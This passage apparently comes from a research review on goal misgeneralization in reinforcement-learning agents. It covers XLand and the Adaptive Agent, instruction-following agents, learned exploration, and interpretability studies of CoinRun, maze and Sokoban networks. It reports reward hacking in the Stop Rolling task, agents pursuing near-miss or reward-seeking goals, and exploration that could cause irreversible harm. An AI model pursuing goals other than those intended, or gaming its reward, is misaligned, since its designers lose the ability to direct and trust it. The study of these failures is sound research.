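A near-miss agent is harder to notice than the mouse because its behaviour changes whenever the designers change g, so it looks obedient. If we treat each combination of a world and a goal as a level, the first theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggests that a near-miss reading can survive when the levels that penalize it are rare enough.

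In XLand, the meaning of g depended heavily on the reward. To encourage exploration, the team trained the first two generations of agents with the reward |rₜ − rₜ₋₁|, since an agent that can't see its reward risks losing it every time it changes something. This rewards the agent whenever g becomes true and again whenever it stops being true, so for these agents g described something to switch on and off. After two generations, the best agent earned some reward in 91 per cent of the test tasks, but its score at the tenth percentile of tasks was only 23 per cent of the reference score, which the team estimated for each task so that it could compare scores across tasks. Later generations began by imitating their predecessors but trained on the ordinary reward, which made g something to keep true, and the final agent reached 82 per cent.

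A faithful agent can also behave in ways its designers didn't intend. In a hand-made task called Stop Rolling, a purple sphere starts at the top of a slope, and g requires that the sphere not touch the red floor and that the agent not hold it. An agent from the fourth generation lifted the sphere and dropped it, collecting reward while it was in the air. The final agent threw the sphere up the slope and used its own body to block the way down, often pinning the sphere against a wall. Both agents satisfied g, and only the task's name suggests that the first agent's solution wasn't the intended one. Because the problem was that g didn't fully capture the intended task, this is closer to reward hacking than to inner misalignment.

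### A value for each part of the goal

The XLand agent's network includes a goal-attention module, which handles goals with several options. A recurrent network first summarizes what the agent has seen, without using the goal. The module then uses g to pick out what matters in this summary for the whole goal, and does the same for each option separately. For each option, it estimates the agent's expected return if it focused on that option until the end of the attempt. If an option's estimate exceeds the estimate for the whole goal, the network chooses its action from that option's version of the summary.

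The design is based on the fact that, when a goal offers alternatives, the best possible return on the whole goal is at least as high as the best possible return on any one option. The team added terms to the training loss that push the agent's estimates to satisfy this constraint. In one comparison, they first removed another component of the training method, then replaced the module with a simpler network, which lowered performance by roughly a further 30 per cent.

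One of the team's case studies shows how the module works. The goal had three options, including putting a black pyramid on an orange floor and putting it near a yellow sphere. The agent could see the pyramid and the floor but not the sphere, which was behind it. Its estimate for the whole goal was closest to its estimate for the floor option, and it picked up the pyramid. About 2.5 seconds into the attempt, it saw the sphere. Its estimate for the sphere option rose sharply, and it took the pyramid there instead.

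This episode is evidence that the agent neither commits to the first option it finds possible nor has a fixed preference for orange floors. It can't distinguish between the four kinds of agent in the table. A near-miss agent that wanted the pyramid near anything yellow would also have changed course, as would a reward-seeking agent, since the module compares estimates of future reward. Nothing in the scene gave a conditional agent a reason to deviate from g. It is also a single episode that the researchers selected as an illustration.

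The estimates in XLand are more informative about the agent's choices than the critic's were in CoinRun, because they help select the internal state from which the network acts. In CoinRun, the agent ran straight past the place with the highest estimate. But XLand's designers built this comparison of estimates into the network, so it isn't evidence that training alone produced a search over options. The network compares a handful of numbers, much as the belief-table program does when it opens the most probable door.

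### Changing the goal halfway through

During training, each agent's goal stayed the same throughout each attempt. The XLand team tested whether the final agent could cope with a change of goal partway through. They took 500 tasks with single-relation goals from the test set and made the attempts one and a half times as long as usual. The agent pursued one goal for the first third of each attempt, then received a different one. The other players did nothing. The researchers scored only the period after the change, and compared the agent with a copy whose memory they erased when the goal changed. The two scores were almost identical.

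The result makes it unlikely that the agent reads g once and stores the goal in memory for the rest of the attempt. Because g never changed during an attempt in training, the network could have learned to ignore it after the first few steps. Pursuing one goal also does not seem to leave a lasting preference that interferes with the next, at least over this length of time.

A near-miss agent would pass the test as easily as a faithful one. The agent and its copy would misread the new goal in the same way, so the error would lower both scores equally and the comparison would not reveal it. A reward-seeking agent would also switch, because g is its best clue to what will earn reward. The test is also unlikely to expose a conditional agent, because the goals are so simple and the players don't move.

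By the time the goal changed, the agent had spent 450 steps in the world, while its copy had forgotten everything. If remembering the layout helps, one might expect the agent to do better than its copy. It may have made little use of that memory, or the benefit may have hidden a small loss from the change of goal, and the averages don't distinguish between the two.

All these tests also used goals from the grammar that generated the training goals. The team kept the test games out of training, but built them from the same three colours, four shapes and small set of relations. Good scores on these games are evidence that the agent can combine familiar parts in new ways, but they provide little evidence about how it would interpret a goal with an unfamiliar part.

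### Preferences that the goal does not mention

Another XLand experiment is more relevant to the conditional agent. An agent could satisfy its goal by placing either of two spheres on a certain floor, while another player wanted one of the spheres on a different floor. Both spheres were the same distance from the target, so the only reason to prefer the uncontested one was to avoid a conflict. The researchers took 13 versions of the final generation, saved at different points in training, and played every version against every other in 1,000 worlds per pairing. Versions with more training chose the uncontested sphere more often, even though this did not necessarily increase their average return in this game.

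Training on other tasks had therefore given the agent a tendency that isn't part of g. The agent could satisfy its goal with either sphere, so this isn't yet disobedience. A conditional agent would keep avoiding the conflict even when that meant failing at g.

Other games suggest that the tendency is weaker than that. In King of the Hill, where the agent earns reward only while it is alone at the top, it pushes other players away. In a version of rock-paper-scissors played with coloured spheres, the final agent stole the yellow sphere its opponent was holding, although it could have countered the opponent peacefully by holding the purple sphere. At least in these games, a preference for avoiding conflict did not override the goal. Other preferences might override it, and designers would have to guess what they are before building a task to expose them.

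### When the goal and the reward disagree

An agent that pursues its given goal g and an agent that seeks reward behave alike as long as satisfying g is the only thing that raises the reward. Adding more goals to the training set doesn't help distinguish them, because the program calculates the reward from g every time. They can behave differently only if someone changes the setup so that the reward no longer depends on g alone.

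The Adaptive Agent, introduced in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), receives an encoding of its goal and the reward from the previous step, which are the inputs such a test would need. No one has reported running this test, so what follows is a thought experiment. Suppose researchers let an agent of this kind act in an ordinary world but control its reward input by hand.

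| Situation | Faithful agent | Reward-seeking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal satisfied, reward input 0 | Keeps the goal satisfied | Looks for something else that pays |
| Goal not satisfied, reward input 1 | Keeps working towards the goal | Keeps doing whatever it is doing |

The predictions are less clear-cut than they appear in the table, because a faithful agent may treat the reward as evidence about whether the goal is satisfied. Suppose the agent judges from what it sees that the pyramid is 90 per cent likely to be near enough to the sphere. In training, the reward was never 0 when the goal was satisfied, so by Bayes' rule a single reward of 0 reduces that probability to zero, and the agent will move the pyramid again. It may look to an observer as though the agent cares only about the reward.

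A better version would give the agent a goal it is unlikely to misunderstand, such as holding a purple sphere, but reward it for something unrelated, such as standing on an orange floor. This could be repeated over several trials of one episode so that the agent had time to learn what earns reward. A reward-seeking agent should end up going straight to the floor, while one faithful to its given goal should keep picking up the sphere. Even then, an agent whose goal and reward had always matched before might do something else, and we would learn little about what it pursues.

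The distinction could matter after training, when there may be no program to calculate a reward but the network still needs a reward value as input. If designers always set that value to 0, a reward-seeking agent would constantly be told that it was failing, and might abandon tasks it had already completed.

Researchers can't run this test on the original XLand agent, because its policy has no reward input to change. The reward from the previous step goes only to a separate value estimate that the team used to speed up training. Like Leike's agent that never sees its reward, this agent could only seek its own internal estimate of whether g is satisfied when it acts. If that estimate is wrong in some situations, the agent will satisfy a slightly different goal in them, so for this agent reward-seeking amounts to a near-miss reading. Researchers could look for such a reading by changing what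 the agent sees, for instance by adding an object that resembles a purple sphere but isn't one.

### Goals described in words

XLand's formulas have exact definitions but can express only what the grammar allows, while ordinary language can express far more. *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces* (Starace, 2023) explores whether describing the task to agents in words can make them more likely to learn the intended goal.

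CoinRun shows why giving the agent its goal in words might work. When the coin is always by the wall, the reward doesn't distinguish getting the coin from reaching the wall, but the instruction "get the coin" does. The instruction helps only if the agent has a reason to connect the word "coin" with the object. The network can ignore an instruction that is the same in every level. It can also ignore the difference if half the levels come with "get the coin" and the rest with "go to the wall", because running right satisfies both. The agent therefore still needs tasks in which the two goals require different behavior, but those tasks don't have to be CoinRun levels. The main attraction of language is that an agent could learn what a coin is in one game and use the word in another, though designers would still depend on the meaning carrying over.

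Instruction-following agents do make mistakes of this kind. *STEVE-1* (2023) presents an agent that plays the video game Minecraft by following text or video instructions. When the researchers prompted it with a video of someone punching a cow, it sometimes ran to the nearest animal of any kind and punched that instead. They list this among its most common mistakes and relate it to goal misgeneralization. They think the cause is probably MineCLIP, the model that turns instructions into numbers for the agent, because it may give similar instructions similar numbers. The behavior is useful when no cow is nearby and another animal is the best available substitute, so it counts as a near-miss reading only when the agent could have reached a cow.

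The researchers also noticed that such mistakes became rarer with more training data. When they asked an agent trained on less data to look up and punch a tree to get wood, it often looked up and punched the air. With more data, the agent first walked over to a tree. This is encouraging, but it rests on a few examples, and the researchers call for closer measurement. The agent that punched the air may also have lacked the skill to do the task, in which case the improvement is not evidence about its goals.

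Instructions may also leave part of the agent's goal open. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) studied a simple environment where designers could specify some goals through an explicit input but not others. Their agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the researchers often could not explain why an agent chose one over another. The researchers suggest that subtle features of the environment act as a second, hidden goal input. If so, a designer who changes g controls only part of what the agent pursues, and a room's layout or an object's position could determine the rest. The agent would then look inconsistent to anyone watching only g. This would be a form of conditional following in which the competing influence is a feature of the scene, so testing more instructions in the same few scenes would not reveal it.

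Another approach treats the instruction as an incomplete statement of the goal. Ma (2024) describes a system that infers a user's goal from conversation and tracks how uncertain it is. For each of several possible goals, the system prompts a language model to play a person with that goal and measures how likely that person would be to say what the user said. It then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each goal.

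For example, suppose pancakes and a cake seem equally likely before a shopper asks for flour, eggs and milk. If someone making pancakes would ask for these with probability 0.3 and someone baking a cake with probability 0.1, the request raises the probability of pancakes to 75 per cent. A system that still assigns a 25 per cent probability to a cake has a reason to ask before it leaves out the sugar, but one that assumes pancakes does not. Ma tested the method on grocery shopping in text and in a robot simulation.

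Inference of this kind addresses slight misreadings of the instruction, but it depends on the list of possible goals including the right one and on the language model simulating its roles realistically. It does not help when an agent understands the instruction correctly but acts on something else.

### Agents that set their own targets

Some planning agents generate part of their own goal input. They produce a target, which is a state or set of states to reach on the way to their goal, and act to reach it instead of planning every step. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the models generating these targets sometimes produce ones that the agent can never reach, or can't reach from its current situation. Most of the agents he examined accepted such targets without evaluating them and behaved erratically when trying to reach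 them.

These agents may follow their targets faithfully and still fail because the generator wrote a faulty target. Training can encourage this failure if the agent practises only on targets it has reached, since it then sees no impossible ones. XLand's training filter, which discarded tasks the agent could make no progress on, may have had a similar effect by removing most impossible goals.

Zhao's remedy is an evaluator, a separate component that learns to estimate whether a target is feasible so that the agent can reject infeasible ones. Adding an evaluator significantly improved the performance of several kinds of planning agent. But the evaluator checks only whether the agent can reach a target, not whether the designers would want it to. If someone asked such an agent to punch a cow and its generator proposed the nearest sheep, the evaluator would approve the target because the sheep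 is easy to reach.

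## Learned exploration: a means to reward or a drive of its own

A description of the goal doesn't tell an agent how to reach it, so in an unfamiliar world the agent has to try things out. Training rewards these experiments when they lead to the goal. An agent could come to value experimenting for its own sake, much as the agent in Keys and Chests kept collecting keys it had no use for.

### Thrown objects and shuffled cubes

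*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* describes two episodes in which the final XLand agent appeared to experiment. In the first, the agent had to get near a purple pyramid on an upper floor, but no ramp led up to it. The program that generates training worlds never produces this situation. The agent walked around the raised block and began throwing objects. About five seconds into the attempt, a slab landed partly on the upper floor. The agent fixed it in place with a gadget that freezes an object for five seconds, then walked up it to the pyramid.

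The researchers offer two explanations for the throwing. The agent may have been looking for a ramp underneath the objects, or it may have had a habit of "trying to increase the entropy of the environment" when it didn't know what to do. If the second explanation is right, the slab landed there by luck, and the agent's skill was in recognizing it as a ramp.

In the second episode, the agent had to put a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one, but not near each other. The solution is a line with the purple cube in the middle. The agent first pushed all three together, then kept looking at the result and rearranging them. After about 50 seconds it found a working arrangement by chance, looked at it and stopped. It never saw its reward, so it had to judge from the scene whether it had met the goal.

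The researchers suggest that this could be a "fallback" for tasks the agent can't solve straight away. A simple rule would produce the same behaviour: move the objects mentioned in the goal when it doesn't hold, and leave them alone when it does. An agent following this rule needs to recognize when the goal holds, but it doesn't need a plan or any liking for experiments. The agent did stop, which is some evidence against a strong liking for moving cubes, although this is a single episode that the researchers chose as an illustration.

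The Adaptive Agent has more to discover because its version of XLand has production rules, which can be hidden from it. These rules replace some objects with others when a condition holds, such as a yellow sphere being near a black cube. In Wrong Pair Disappears, the agent has to hold a black cube, but there isn't one at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube, and another destroys the objects needed to make it. According to *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, the agent tries different combinations in its early trials until it finds the solution or reaches a dead end. Once it has a solution, it collects the right objects more efficiently in later trials.

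The Adaptive Agent also explores less when it is shown the solution. In the first trial, another agent controlled its body while it watched through its own camera. When the solution involved one or two rules, the Adaptive Agent usually triggered the right rule immediately in the next trial. With three or more, it tended to remember only some of them and kept exploring. This suggests that its exploration responds to missing information and isn't a blind habit of trying everything. The result is still consistent with curiosity, because a curious agent would also lose interest in a rule it already knew.

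### Exploring for information and exploring for its own sake

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, define exploration as choosing actions to learn about the environment and so make better decisions. Exploration in this sense is a means to reward. An agent values exploration for its own sake if it would give up reward to learn something it can't use, or simply to do something new.

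A choice between two slot machines shows the difference. The safe machine pays 1 with a known probability of 0.55. The other pays 1 with an unknown probability, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so its first pull is worth 0.50 on average. If that pull pays, the estimate for the next one rises to 2/3, and if it doesn't, the estimate drops to 1/3. With two pulls left, an agent can try the unknown machine and stay with it only if it pays:

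0.50 + ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 0.55 = 1.108

Two pulls of the safe machine are worth 1.10, slightly less than exploring. With one pull left, there is no later choice for exploring to improve.

| Pulls left | Try the unknown machine first, then choose the better one | Stay with the safe machine |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.725 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 1.108 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

An agent that explores only as a means will therefore try the unknown machine when it has two or three pulls left, but not when it has one. Suppose another agent gets extra satisfaction b, measured in units of reward, from each pull of the unknown machine. It will choose that machine even on the last pull if b is more than 0.05. If b is smaller, the two agents make the same choices, so this test can't distinguish them.

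### What the last trial can reveal

The Adaptive Agent has the information it needs to stop exploring at the right time. Its inputs include the number of trials remaining, up to five, and the seconds left in the current trial. Exploration that continued into the last trial might therefore be evidence that exploring is a drive of its own.

A trial in the Adaptive Agent's version of XLand lasts between 10 and 40 seconds, so something the agent learns in the first few seconds can earn it reward in the rest. Exploring in the last trial is like exploring on the last pull of a bandit, with no reward left to gain from it, only if the agent already knows a good solution or has too little time left to use a new one. Even then, the agent might explore because training hadn't taught it to use the clock properly.

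The published scores give the agent's reward only in the final trial of episodes with 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 or 13 trials. These scores rise with the number of trials on more than 80 per cent of the test tasks, and in Wrong Pair Disappears the score after eight trials is close to that of a copy fine-tuned on the researchers' hand-made tasks. A strong drive to explore would have lowered these scores, because the agent earns nothing while its goal is unsatisfied. A weak drive could be hard to distinguish from clumsy movement, and the fine-tuned copy may have inherited that drive.

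First-trial scores were almost identical in one-trial and eight-trial episodes. One might expect a lower score in the longer episodes, where an agent that expects seven more trials can give up some reward in the first to learn more.

This may be the best policy for XLand. An agent that doesn't yet know how to reach its goal loses no reward by exploring, however many trials remain. The researchers also suggest that training may have made the agent short-sighted, because it rewarded success in every trial and discounted later rewards. In the slot-machine example with two pulls left, exploring is worthwhile only if a reward on the second pull counts for at least 86 per cent as much as one on the first. The Adaptive Agent's longest trials last 300 steps. If an agent discounted by 0.999 at each step, a reward 300 steps later would count for only 74 per cent as much as an immediate one.

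The matching scores would also fit an agent that explores at the start of every trial out of habit. They show that the agent doesn't adjust its exploration to the number of trials in a way that affects its score, but they don't show why it explores.

The hand-made task Don't Act would make a better test. Its goal is already satisfied when the trial starts, and the world contains two objects. If the agent touches or lifts either of them, that object disappears and the agent can't earn any more reward in that trial. Nothing the agent could discover would improve on a goal that already holds, so an agent that explores only as a means to reward should leave the objects alone from the first trial on. An agent with a drive to handle objects would touch them anyway. Researchers would have to watch what the agent touched as well as count its reward, since it might also bump into an object by accident.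 As with the agent that falls into a pit, repeating the trial within an episode would help distinguish a mistake from a preference.

The Adaptive Agent's task selection may work against a drive to explore for its own sake. It favours tasks on which the agent predicts reward poorly in the last trial. The researchers ignored errors in earlier trials because exploration makes those errors large even when the agent is doing the right thing. If needless exploration caused unexpected losses in the last trial, training would tend to return to those tasks, and the lost reward would discourage the habit.

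### Exploration without a reason to explore

Rentschler and Roberts tested which conditions lead an agent to explore without a bonus for exploring. They fine-tuned a small language model to choose among three slot machines whose payout rates stayed the same for a random number of trials, 30 on average in the main experiment. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect knowledge scores 1, the agent scored 0.704, compared with 0.614 for Thompson sampling, a standard method. When the payout rates lasted only one trial on average, the agent's score fell to 0.043. It also fell to about zero when the model's memory was too short. These results fit the view that exploration is a means to reward, because the agent did well only when it could remember what it learned and use it again.

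In another version, training gave the agent no credit for rewards in later trials. Exploring could no longer increase the return it was trained to maximize, yet the agent still explored and did about as well. In a grid-world where it had to find a path across a frozen lake, the same change lowered its score from 0.670 to 0.408, so planning for later trials mattered there.

The researchers attribute the surprising result to an effect that resembles Thompson sampling. For each machine, Thompson sampling draws a plausible payout rate from a probability distribution based on the results so far, then picks the machine with the highest draw. Machines with uncertain rates sometimes get high draws and are tried, but the choices become more consistent as evidence accumulates. The trained network's choices also varied widely at first and became more regular with experience. The network could produce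 this variation without aiming to gather information.

This makes the last-trial test harder to interpret. An agent that tries an unfamiliar object with no time left to benefit might have a drive to explore, or its choices might vary when it has little evidence. To tell these apart, researchers could subtract a small amount of reward for each try. An agent whose drive outweighs the penalty should keep trying unfamiliar objects, while one whose choices vary only because its estimates are uncertain should stop once it has learned that trying them loses more reward than it gains.

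*Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) also gets exploration from reward alone. Its training objective treats the agent as able to retry when it is uncertain, which makes trying a doubtful option worthwhile. In Craftax, a large open-ended game environment, the method was competitive with a well-tuned standard method that explicitly rewards varied actions. The result concerns exploration while the weights are still changing, so it is only indirect evidence about agents that explore through memory. Still, it suggests that designers can get useful exploration without directly rewarding it as an end in itself.

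### Rewarding an agent for undoing its goal

The first two generations of XLand agents earned reward for switching the goal between satisfied and unsatisfied, rather than just for satisfying it. The team calls this self reward-play and compares it to a game in which the agent plays both sides in turn without a reset. A discount of zero after each switch cut off all credit for later rewards, so training pushed the agent to reach the next switch as quickly as possible.

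Suppose an agent satisfies its goal at step 101 of a 900-step attempt and leaves it satisfied. Without discounting, it earns 800 under the ordinary reward but only 1 under self reward-play. An agent that instead switches the goal between satisfied and unsatisfied every ten steps from then on earns 400 under the ordinary reward and 80 under self reward-play.

The method worked well as a way to start training. Together with automatic task selection, it produced agents that earned some reward in 84 per cent of test tasks after 16 billion steps. Without these methods, the agents learned no meaningful policy.

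Later generations could have inherited a preference for change through distillation, in which each generation began training by imitating its predecessor. In an experiment that resembled the third generation's training, this imitation lasted for the first 4 billion of 20 billion steps. Three rounds of distillation separated the final agent from the last one trained with self reward-play.

The ordinary reward would have penalized a habit of undoing satisfied goals, since that habit halves the return in the example above. It puts much less pressure on a habit of disturbing things while the goal is unsatisfied, because the agent then has no reward to lose. If early goals can outlast the training that produced them, a trace of self reward-play would be most likely to survive in this second habit. The throwing in the world without a ramp could be such a trace, but it could also be ordinary exploration,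 which the later reward also encouraged. Training a similar line of agents with a different method of early exploration, and counting how often they throw objects when stuck, would help to distinguish these explanations.

The Adaptive Agent's exploration needs another explanation. It also began training by imitating another agent, but that agent had learned from the ordinary reward, without self reward-play or any other added reward. The Adaptive Agent still tries out combinations of objects, so an agent can learn to experiment without being rewarded for undoing its own success.

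### When exploring costs reward

Meta-learned agents can also explore too little. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) shows that standard methods can teach an agent to avoid exploring if exploration means giving up reward at first.

This happens because exploration increases expected reward only once the agent can use what it finds. In the slot-machine example with two pulls left, trying the unknown machine and then choosing at random gives an expected reward of 1.025, compared with 1.10 for playing safe. Exploring is worthwhile only if the agent then chooses the better machine more than 95 per cent of the time. An untrained agent can't do this, so training teaches it to play safe, and it never gets the practice it would need to use new information well.

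Norman and Clune tested this with a slot machine that always paid 0.5, alongside others that paid 0 on average but could pay much more. In four of five training runs, Duan and colleagues' memory-based method produced an agent that pulled only the safe machine, earning exactly 50 in 100 pulls. When the safe machine paid 0 instead, the same method produced agents that explored well.

A similar failure occurred in generated mazes with three reward locations. Each location had a 30 per cent chance of giving a reward of +1 and otherwise gave −1, and the agent couldn't tell which by looking. In all five runs, the standard memory-based agent learned to stay in one spot and spin.

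First-Explore avoids the problem by training two policies. The exploring policy is rewarded only when its discoveries help the other policy, which is trained to maximize reward in the current trial. After training, the designers choose how many trials to explore before switching to the second policy. In the slot-machine task, the two policies together earned 127.7 on average, compared with 56.1 for the standard method. In the mazes, they earned 0.47, and no policy can score above 0.64.

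Norman and Clune suspect that the Adaptive Agent might also struggle to give up reward, because it seems to maximize its return in the current trial regardless of later trials. They didn't test this. If they are right, the agent's experiments in XLand are better explained by its having no reward to lose than by a drive to explore strong enough to compete with reward.

Their own method comes closer to separating exploration from reward by design. The exploring policy is trained only to help the other policy, regardless of the rewards and penalties it meets along the way. They think it could develop something like curiosity on a suitable series of tasks. It would still stop after the chosen number of trials, because the switch is outside the policy.

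### Exploration without a reset

Norman and Clune point out that such a policy could be unsafe outside a simulation. A robot chef trying a new recipe might damage the kitchen or endanger people, because penalties have little effect on its exploring policy. They suggest adding a safety penalty to the exploring policy's own training.

An agent that explores only as a means to reward could cause the same damage. XLand's reward doesn't penalize throwing objects around on the way to the goal. The Adaptive Agent's tasks contain dead ends, which discourage it from triggering every rule it finds, but a dead end can ruin at most the rest of the trial. Then the world resets and the agent can use what it learned.

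Suppose a familiar method earns 0.6 per trial, and an untried one has an even chance of earning 1 per trial or leading to a dead end that earns nothing. If the world resets after each trial, trying the new method first earns 4.5 on average over six trials: 6 if it works, and 3 from returning to the familiar method if it doesn't. Using only the familiar method earns 3.6. If the world doesn't reset, the agent stays in the dead end for all six trials, and the average for trying the new method drops to 3. An agent that keeps exploring as it did in training will then make the worse choice, even though its objective is correct, because it wrongly expects a reset.

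A drive to explore would be harder to control than exploration that serves as a means to reward. Designers can reduce exploration as a means by showing the agent a solution, as the demonstrations did for short tasks, or by telling it that no time remains, if it has learned to use that information. A drive could persist after either step. Even an agent without a drive has more reason to experiment when it expects to keep working for a long time. In the slot-machine example, the benefit of exploring first rises from less than 0.01 with two pulls left to 0.075 with three. Some such experiments by language-model agents with access to real computers could be hard to undo.

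Too little exploration is also risky. The GoalCycle3D agent kept following a bad leader despite repeated penalties, when trying a different sphere might have shown it the right order. Suppressing all exploration would make such mistakes harder to correct, so designers would do better to penalize the kinds of experiments that cause lasting harm and to include worlds without resets in training.

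## What the inside of trained agents shows about goals and planning

An agent that throws objects around when it is stuck may be looking for a ramp, or it may just have a habit of disturbing things. When its behaviour fits both explanations, researchers can look inside the network. In small agents they have found features that represent objects, target locations and whole plans. It is less clear whether anyone has found an inner objective.

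### Three ways to look inside

A network turns what the agent sees into an action through layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, which change from step to step.

To probe a network, researchers record its activations in many situations and train a simple classifier to predict some property from them, such as whether the agent is holding a cube. If the classifier does well on new situations, the activations contain information about that property. In attribution, researchers calculate how much each part of the network or the image contributed to an output, such as the critic's value estimate. In an intervention, they change the activations or weights and check whether the agent's behaviour changes as predicted.

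Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) point out in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe reads. Suppose an agent in the four-door task has a memory cell that only counts trials. The best possible agent has always found the reward by the end of the fourth trial, so a probe that reads only this counter can guess whether the agent has found it yet, and will be right after 90 per cent of trials. But the agent may choose its doors without using the counter. If researchers changed the counter and the agent still opened the same doors, that would be good evidence that the cell played no part in the choice.

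Attribution comes closer to showing what the network uses, because it follows the network's own calculation, but it gives only an estimate that people must interpret. An intervention tests that estimate directly. It needs a control, because a large enough edit can disrupt any behaviour. Researchers often use a random edit of the same size.

### Objects in CoinRun

In an early study of this kind, *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained a network without memory on CoinRun for about 2 billion steps, after which it failed only about one level in 200. They traced the critic's value estimate back to a middle layer and grouped the activations there into features. Many features responded to recognizable things, such as coins, enemies, buzzsaws and the ends of platforms. The method also explained some errors. At one point the estimated chance of success jumped from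 95 to 98 per cent because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape next to a wall for a coin.

The researchers then edited the weights to make the agent blind to buzzsaws. Over 10,000 levels, the share that the agent lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent, while its other failures hardly changed. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible instead, the unedited agent lost 32.2 per cent of levels to them. The feature therefore helps the agent avoid buzzsaws, but it can't be the only one that does.

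Hilton and colleagues could find such features only in networks trained on many game levels. This led them to the diversity hypothesis, that people can usually interpret a network's features at a particular level of detail, such as whole objects, if training varied enough at that level of detail, but not otherwise. CoinRun's generator varies the arrangement of objects, and the features they could interpret were of objects. To test the hypothesis, they varied the number of game levels used in training and trained two networks for each number. Two researchers then rated each network's features. The table gives averages.

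| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The ratings were subjective. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5 per cent of the features interpretable and the other rated 8.75 per cent interpretable. The raters could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

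If the hypothesis is right, the variety that may encourage learned optimizers would also make them easier to inspect. But it applies only to what varies in training, so it gives no reason to expect a readable feature for an objective that stays the same across all of a network's tasks.

### Satisfied goals in XLand

In 2021, the XLand team recorded 30,000 episodes of its final agent on test tasks and collected activations from three parts of the network: the recurrent network that summarizes what the agent has seen, the part that encodes the goal, and the goal-attention module, which combines the two.

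They sorted each collection with a self-organizing map, a disc of points that each stand for one pattern of activations. For every recorded pattern, the training procedure finds the closest point and moves it a little nearer to the pattern, along with its neighbours on the disc. Neighbouring points therefore come to stand for similar patterns. The researchers then calculated, for each point, how often a property held in the situations assigned to it, and used that share to guess whether the property held in a given situation. They scored the guesses by balanced accuracy:

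balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of true cases recognized + share of false cases recognized)

If an agent is in a rewarding state 10 per cent of the time, always guessing "no" gives an ordinary accuracy of 90 per cent but a balanced accuracy of only 50 per cent. The team counted a property as represented if balanced accuracy was at least 80 per cent.

Whether the agent was in a rewarding state passed this threshold, although the agent never receives its reward as an input. A stricter version of the property, which also required the network's predictions about the relevant relations to be correct, passed too. The state of all the relations in the goal, including those in options the agent was not pursuing, did not pass in any of the three parts. The researchers conclude that the agent has a good picture of its situation, but one limited mainly to the option it is working on.

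The number of options in the goal showed up in the goal encoding but no longer in the output of the goal-attention module, probably because the later stages don't need it to choose an action.

The representation of a rewarding state is XLand's closest match to Leike's idea that an agent without access to its reward must have its own internal version of the reward function. Finding this representation is less surprising than it sounds, because the designers also trained part of the network to predict which relations hold. The negative result is even weaker evidence, because a two-dimensional map of high-dimensional activations may miss information that a probe would find.

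The analysis reports no interventions on these representations, so it doesn't show that the agent uses them. The trial counter in the four-door example would pass the same threshold for "the agent has found the reward", with a balanced accuracy of 87 per cent. The three-cube puzzle would suit an intervention. While the cubes were still wrongly arranged, researchers could replace the agent's activations with ones that indicate a rewarding state. If the agent then stopped moving the cubes, but didn't stop after random replacements, that would be good evidence that the representation helps determine when it stops.

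### A target that researchers can move

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, intervened on one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 region in the upper right corner of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes goes towards the corner.

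Mini and colleagues first tried to predict the mouse's choice from three distances. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate, their predictions were 82.4 per cent accurate, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict the choice even after they controlled for the length of the route. A mouse can't walk through walls, so this distance should not affect the effort of reaching the cheese. The cheese seems to attract the mouse more when it looks close. Mini and colleagues describe the network as having several goals that depend on context.

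Halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels, each 16 by 16. In 11 of these channels, high values marked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the values in these 11 channels with values recorded in other mazes. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese had been in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it had been in the same place. These channels therefore affect behaviour mainly by encoding the position of the cheese.

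Setting just one of the 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the mouse to the matching part of the maze. The edit worked best for places near the route to the upper right corner, and the mouse sometimes ignored it, as it sometimes ignores real cheese. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than editing all 11 channels, so the network must have other ways of finding cheese.

The researchers also calculated the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting this difference made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. With a similar edit for the corner, adding made the mouse more likely to go there, but subtracting did not make it less likely. One would not expect this if the network stored an adjustable number for how much it values each place.

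The channels that Mini and colleagues describe as representing a goal might be better described as representing the cheese's location. Changing the represented location would redirect an agent whose goal is cheese, even though its goal stayed the same. The researchers report that subtracting the cheese difference often has the same effect as preventing the network from seeing cheese. The edits therefore show that the network uses a target's location, but not where it stores the standard that makes cheese a target.

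### Plans in Sokoban

Moving towards visible cheese takes little planning, so later studies turned to Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 board. The player can't pull boxes, so a single mistake, such as pushing a box into the wrong corner, can make the level impossible to solve.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent of a type Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no model of how moves change the board and no planning procedure. Its network has three layers with memory and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. The researchers trained the agent for 250 million steps on generated levels.

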